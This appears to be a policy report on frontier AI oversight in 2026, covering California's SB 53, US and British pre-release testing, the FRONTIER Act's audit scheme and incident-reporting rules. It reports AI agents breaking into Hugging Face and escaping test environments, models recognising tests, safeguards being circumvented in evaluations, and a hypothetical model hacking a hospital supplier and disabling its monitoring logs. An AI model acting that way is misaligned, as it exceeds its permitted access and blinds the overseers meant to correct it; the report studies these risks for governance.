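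OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability. It had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it based its judgement on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

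Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI's defence has a weakness, because the company set out its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model instead of first amending the framework and publishing a justification, as SB 53 provides. If the interpretation changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification subject to that procedure.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty appears to have followed, and the public still does not know whether the state cleared OpenAI, is investigating it, or never investigated.

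In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, this would have been a clearer test of the law than OpenAI's case, because a court would have had much less to interpret with a numerical limit.

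### Does the law reward weak promises?

After these disputes, a company might decide never to put a number in its plan. This is the main objection to SB 53, which requires developers to keep only the promises they make themselves and so gives them a reason to promise little.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for it. The company's detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to add safeguards or pause when a model reached certain abilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher notes that this framework defines tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which California cannot enforce, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from that policy.

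Other companies have written less. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes xAI's framework as barebones and its account of the company's practices as cursory, but concludes that it complies with SB 53. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described a drawback of strict promises. If finding a dangerous ability would force a company to slow down while its rivals carry on, its staff come under enormous pressure to find that the model lacks the ability. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but a government that relies on a company's own measurements should expect the pressure to grow with the consequences of the result.

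Supporters of disclosure reply that detailed rules would be worse. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has likewise argued that not prescribing the contents of a plan may be a strength of SB 53. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' plans and check them. Bullock could call xAI's framework thin because its competitors had published theirs, and the Midas Project needed only OpenAI's published documents to make its complaint. Legislators can also use published plans to see which practices are common enough to require of every company.

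The comparison part of this reply holds up well. The claim that courts will enforce companies' promises is so far untested, and a court can do little with a plan too vague to break. Heavier penalties alone might even backfire, because careful lawyers would respond by letting companies promise less.

The remedy would be to set minimum contents for plans, as the European code does. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. Gallagher prefers the American accounting model, in which an expert private body, rather than the audited companies, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. California would need a new statute to do anything similar. New York's office could begin writing rules in January 2027, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California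 software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

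## Government testing before release

In model reports, developers describe their own tests. A government that wants independent evidence has to examine the model itself, preferably before release. The United States and Britain each have a public body that does this, and both depend on developers to hand over their models.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing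 as White House pivots toward safety*.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with a weapon even when it is capable of helping, so testers learn little from the refusal about what someone who stole the weights could get out of the model. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, where officials can presumably compare a model's answers with secrets that the developer's staff may not see.

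The announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no duty to hold back a model that does badly. NIST refers instead to "voluntary product improvements", and testing has led to some. OpenAI said in 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Flaws like these are cheap to fix. Acting on a finding that its model has too much knowledge of pathogens would cost a developer far more, and the announcement leaves that decision to the developer.

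By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Few of the results are public. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many evaluations found something serious, or what the developers did about it.

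### The British tests of Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that doing so was getting harder. It took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

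The AI Security Institute's most consequential published evaluation tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first part of the evaluation, which used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

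Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably do better.

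The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model. This version took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A government that tests only one version of a model may therefore approve a weaker version than the one the developer eventually releases.

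The testing had no legal consequences. Anthropic had already decided to limit Mythos Preview to a small group of partners. The institute advised everyone else to install security updates, control access, and keep good logs.

### From Mythos to the executive order

CAISI's agreements did not address who should get a model like Mythos first, which became a problem for Washington when Anthropic released it in April. Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, so whoever gets it first has an advantage, and Anthropic alone decided who that would be. The release helped motivate President Trump's June 2 order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

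An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump declined to sign it in May, saying he worried it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade him to hold off, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. A critic of the order quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared the signed text with the leaked draft and found that the shorter review period was the only major difference. The critic called it a very small concession given what Trump had said about the draft.

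### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published by the White House, contains the testing rules. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a review process. They had to consult other agencies, including CAISI's parent agency, NIST, which therefore had only an advisory role.

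Their first task was to develop the classified hacking benchmark and set the threshold above which the NSA director designates a model a "covered frontier model".

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for at most 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The framework must protect the developer's secrets.

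Under the order, the government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, and the public later, if at all. Many reports wrongly shorten this to 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The government's access could also be much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum. A developer that offered three days of access would still be within the order's terms.

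Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits what agencies can do under section 3 but does not remove their powers under other laws.

The order has no provision for a bad test result. According to the Brennan Center, it is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before testing is finished, or if the government and the developer disagree about how to fix a problem. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the government.

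### What is known since the August deadline

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation knew nothing of its contents. The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the framework to be kept secret. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it allowed developers to share models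 with foreign governments.

A few details of the White House's AI framework have leaked. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that it exempts open-weight models made by US companies. If so, the exemption is strange, because the case for testing a model before release is strongest when nobody can recall it afterwards.

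The US government does not appear to have published a list of the models it has reviewed, and most of what is known comes from a dispute over British access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, Politico reported, as cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners got the models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration then reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on October 11, as cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute suggests that the United States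 was reviewing new models from both companies that autumn. It also showed that the US government could cut off Britain's access to American models with a request.

As of early December 2026, no government refusal or delay under the framework seems to have become public. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks, but this was the company's own decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

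Responsibility for the policy may shift again. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), it has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. It started work that month with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which falls in early 2027. Johnson also mentions a federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which may be CAISI under a new name.

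### Approval in all but name?

The case that this voluntary system amounts to licensing rests mostly on events in June and July, before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case most fully. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. The department told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, and the company withdrew both models from public access.

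Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities, and it gave them the names of the partners that would get early access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called the limited launch "bad news". He reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the public release, which followed a day later, after a 13-day delay.

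Later in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

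The official's denial is legally correct, because no rule forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which made a request hard to refuse, so "approval in all but name" seems a fair description for GPT-5.6. There is much less evidence about the models released since August. Because the framework is secret, it is impossible to tell whether developers are waiting for permission each time or handing over models for a few weeks and then releasing them as planned.

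The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. It objects that one administration now exercises such a power in secret, without clear authority from Congress. Officials could, for example, make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objects that the public knows neither the evaluation criteria nor the trusted partners.

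The secrecy also favours large companies. Critics worry that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A small developer that has never seen the framework cannot sensibly decide whether to take part. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

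### The European alternative

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The AI Office can question the results, but the developer does not have to wait for officials to run their own tests or approve the release. The Commission may also evaluate a model directly, for example when a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, and can demand access to do so.

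European law requires developers to test their models, while American developers can decline government testing. But European officials mostly assess tests that the company designed and ran. American and British officials can design their own tests, remove a model's safeguards, and draw on classified knowledge. The two approaches would work well together, since a government can require companies to test their models and also run its own tests.

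### What the tests can miss

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the test may have been too short, under-resourced or poorly designed. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes a reassuring result even harder to trust. Removing a model's safeguards before testing does not solve this, because it only stops the model from refusing requests.

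The British institute's hacking tests show how quickly a measure can become useless. Experts estimate how long each task would take a human specialist, and the institute then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. By February 2026, the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the institute could no longer determine the models' limits. The models achieved this under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute had set to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, they succeed too often for the institute to calculate a length at all.

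Testers need time to build harder tests, but US officials have at most 30 days to test a model they have never seen before. Anthropic allowed itself six weeks, with the option of taking longer, just to strengthen the safeguards on one model.

These agencies are also short of people. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, which has proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million. The NSA kept most of its budget but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI. Chris Fall became director of CAISI after his predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out within four days. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA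 does not appear in the plans for the new task force.

Secret criteria make mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks the work. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the benchmark, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, though this would make the review slower and more expensive. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but that reason does not apply to a rule about which hospitals or banks get early access.

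The American review also covers only hacking, and it comes late. The order lets developers ask about models still in development, but the government's access period is tied to the release to trusted partners, and by then a company may have used the model internally for months. The review would have come too late for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Johnson notes that models from Google and Meta also escaped their developers' test environments over the summer. In November Anthropic said that it had given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. It will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones.

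## Independent audits

An auditor checks whether a developer's controls exist, whether they work, and whether the company's public statements are true. For example, if a developer promises in its safety framework that only 20 named employees can copy a model's weights, an auditor would ask for the list, compare it with the access logs, and perhaps try to copy the weights from the account of someone not on the list. A capability test would not show whether the developer had kept this promise, because it examines only the model.

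Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework is good enough (an adequacy assessment). A company with a vague framework would easily pass a compliance audit, so such audits do little about the weak promises that SB 53 allows. Compliance audits would help more with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor inside OpenAI could have found out which safeguards were in place on the day of release.

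### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed audit scheme before Congress. The scheme began in June 2026 as section 112 of Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, the director of CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), and every large frontier developer would have had to hire one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVO would have checked compliance and adequacy twice a year and whenever the director asked. The scheme would have expired after three years.

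The bill that followed in July, H.R. 9925, requires a compliance audit of large developers and, for very large ones, an adequacy assessment as well. It gives the regulator's job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| | June draft | July compliance audit | July IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large | Large and very large | Very large only |
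| Question | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance | Adequacy |
| Frequency | Twice a year, and on request | Once a year | At least twice a year, and on request |
| Who licenses the auditor | Director of CAISI | Nobody | Under Secretary |

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the update still relies on IVOs and a regulator in the Commerce Department but, unlike the July bill, leaves stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but the SAFE AI Act does not.

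### How the July bill would work

The developer chooses and pays the auditor for both kinds of audit. For the compliance audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An IVO must convince the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. But the bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one, or limit how much of an IVO's income may come from a single client.

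Compliance auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework. An IVO has the harder task of judging whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and a very useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous. The bill gives no figures for either the benefits or the risk. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary must decide whether they are adequate.

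Both kinds of auditor get access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The developer may make compliance auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The developer has less freedom to restrict an IVO, which must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. The IVO also examines how the developer uses its models internally, so its review would cover models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

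An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it hard for the company to hide unfavorable findings. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days, and federal officials can demand the full text. The rules for compliance reports are unclear, because one clause gives officials a redacted copy while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever they redact. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing methods, welcomed the bill but asked for clearer audit provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

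If an IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then order the company to suspend the model. Departing from the framework breaks the law, so a compliance audit that finds a departure gives the US attorney general evidence, but it has no automatic consequences.

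An IVO must also report within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The rule is sensible for products that change every few weeks, but it depends on the IVO hearing about the changes. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Without such records, an auditor who asks in December why a company released a model in March would have to rely on people's memories.

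### Audit duties in the states and Europe

Illinois is the only state that has enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers, which starts in 2028. A bill in the New York legislature would require outside verification that a developer complies with its framework. The New York State Senate's text of the bill defines a verifier as someone the developer engages who is not its affiliate, so the company would choose its own verifier there too. Virginia has only told state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, according to DLA Piper.

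Companies that sign the European code of practice must generally have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, but they do not need an outside audit. They may skip the testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Each company reviews whether it followed its own framework, and the AI Office checks that review. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

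### The case for competing verifiers

The idea behind IVOs is older than the bill. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to hire one. The idea's main advocate in American politics is now Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate money.

Supporters argue that rule-making is slow, while a verifier could change its methods within weeks and pay salaries that a government cannot. Verifiers would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the regulator would need only enough staff to supervise a few verifiers. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".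 OpenAI also supports independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The July bill is intended to create that accountability. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

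One objection to independent verification organizations (IVOs) is that they would have a reason to compete on leniency, because the developers they audit are also their customers. Only a handful of companies are big enough to count as very large developers, so an IVO that lost one of them might lose a large part of its income.

### What happened in other industries

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors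 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. It also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat, and nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that way. But many things an AI auditor checks, such as who can copy a model's weights, are as easy to recheck as smoke from a chimney.

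Credit rating is a direct test of whether competition helps. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a smaller agency, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. The companies issuing the bonds paid for these ratings, as AI developers would pay for verification. The agencies also devised ratings for complicated mortgage securities far faster than any regulator could have, but many of those ratings were disastrously wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

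Financial auditing is a more encouraging case. Companies choose and pay their auditors, yet Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned large consulting fees from financially troubled clients were no less likely to warn that the client might fail. They suggested that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. Even so, Congress created a public board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect auditors' work. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The board chooses risky audits to inspect, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

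The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small non-profit could hardly accept the work, since one claim might exceed its total assets. But immunity this broad leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to carelessness. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years before anything exposed it.

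Aviation shows what can happen when a supervisor's technical knowledge falls behind. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that agency officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An IVO is separate from the company it audits, but its supervisor would still need staff who can recognise a poor method. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a single line among its definitions.

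On this evidence, the objection about conflicts of interest is stronger than the argument for competition, but it applies more to developers hiring their own verifiers than to private verification itself. The regulator could assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a common fund, as in Gujarat. IVOs could still compete for licences and develop their own methods. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Requiring some of these repeat assessments, chosen at random, would be a small change.

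### Who could do the work

No organisation holds an IVO licence, because no law yet provides for one. Under the July bill, the adequacy assessments would not start until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, very large developers would have to undergo only the compliance audit. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

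The closest thing to an adequacy assessment so far is probably METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw the unredacted report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, but criticised parts of the reasoning. METR's review of the OpenAI incident was narrower, and OpenAI set its limits. SecureBio, which also has access to Anthropic's models, specialises in biological risk. In each case the developer decided what the outsiders could see and could have refused them access altogether.

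Commercial auditors have a different kind of experience. In January 2025 Schellman, a certification firm, certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing risks from AI, but not that those procedures would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. A capable IVO would need both Schellman's and METR's skills. The July bill lets IVOs subcontract specialist work, though they remain responsible for it.

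Audit methods are also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, objects that the blueprint's third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Frontier developers may need auditors before the methods are ready, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

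## Incident reports, whistleblowers and continuing monitoring

Audits take place once or twice a year, so officials who relied on them alone could learn of a dangerous event months late. Several governments therefore require developers to report safety incidents, meaning events in which a model caused or could have caused severe harm. If a company doesn't report an incident, officials depend on its staff, the victims or outside researchers to tell them.

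### From detection to official response

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has done about it.

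The office must review every report from a developer and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports. The reports are exempt from the public records law. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

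The official response could end there. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change anything. It would have to find another agency with that power.

### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. SB 53 is much narrower and covers four kinds of event:

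- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

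Only the deception clause can cover a near miss. If a thief copies the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

New York copied this definition but shortened the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by prolonging its investigation. Illinois also chose 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

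The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. A model that copies its own weights out of the company falls under the five-day rule, even if nobody is hurt. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

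The broadest definition of an incident is in the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25. A developer would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, even if no one had used them. The bill covers near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented the harm. Moran wants the government to have the information it needs to act quickly, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to committee.

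| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code | June House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commerce Secretary |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 7 days |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Some cybersecurity breaches | Yes |
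| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force | In committee |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act started from California's definition of an incident but removed the requirement of death or injury. Any theft of model weights or "loss of control" would count. Developers would have 72 hours to report it, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not define loss of control, so developers and officials could easily disagree about when it had happened.

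### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that its publicly available model has broken into a hospital supplier's network while working for a customer. The model also disabled the logs the developer uses to monitor it. The supplier loses $20 million, but nobody is hurt. Suppose also that Moran's bill has become law and its regulations are in place.

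The developer would have to notify the Commerce Secretary by March 8, because the model gained unauthorised access and evaded oversight. The Secretary would then have 30 days to inform congressional leaders, or 48 hours if the danger was continuing. The developer should notify the AI Office by March 6 if it classes the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach.

New York and California might never learn of the incident. The damage is far below $1 billion and nobody is injured, so only the deception clause could apply. The developer would have to decide whether disabling the logs was deception and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it answers yes to both, it should report to New York by 9 a.m. on March 4 and to California by March 16. Otherwise, no official would know there had been a decision to review.

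Suppose a patient is injured because supplies arrive late. The model did the same thing as before, but the incident is now arguably a loss of control that caused bodily injury, which the developer must report to both states. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the supplier, though other laws or its contracts might. The public would probably have to wait for the states' anonymised summaries in January 2028.

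### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

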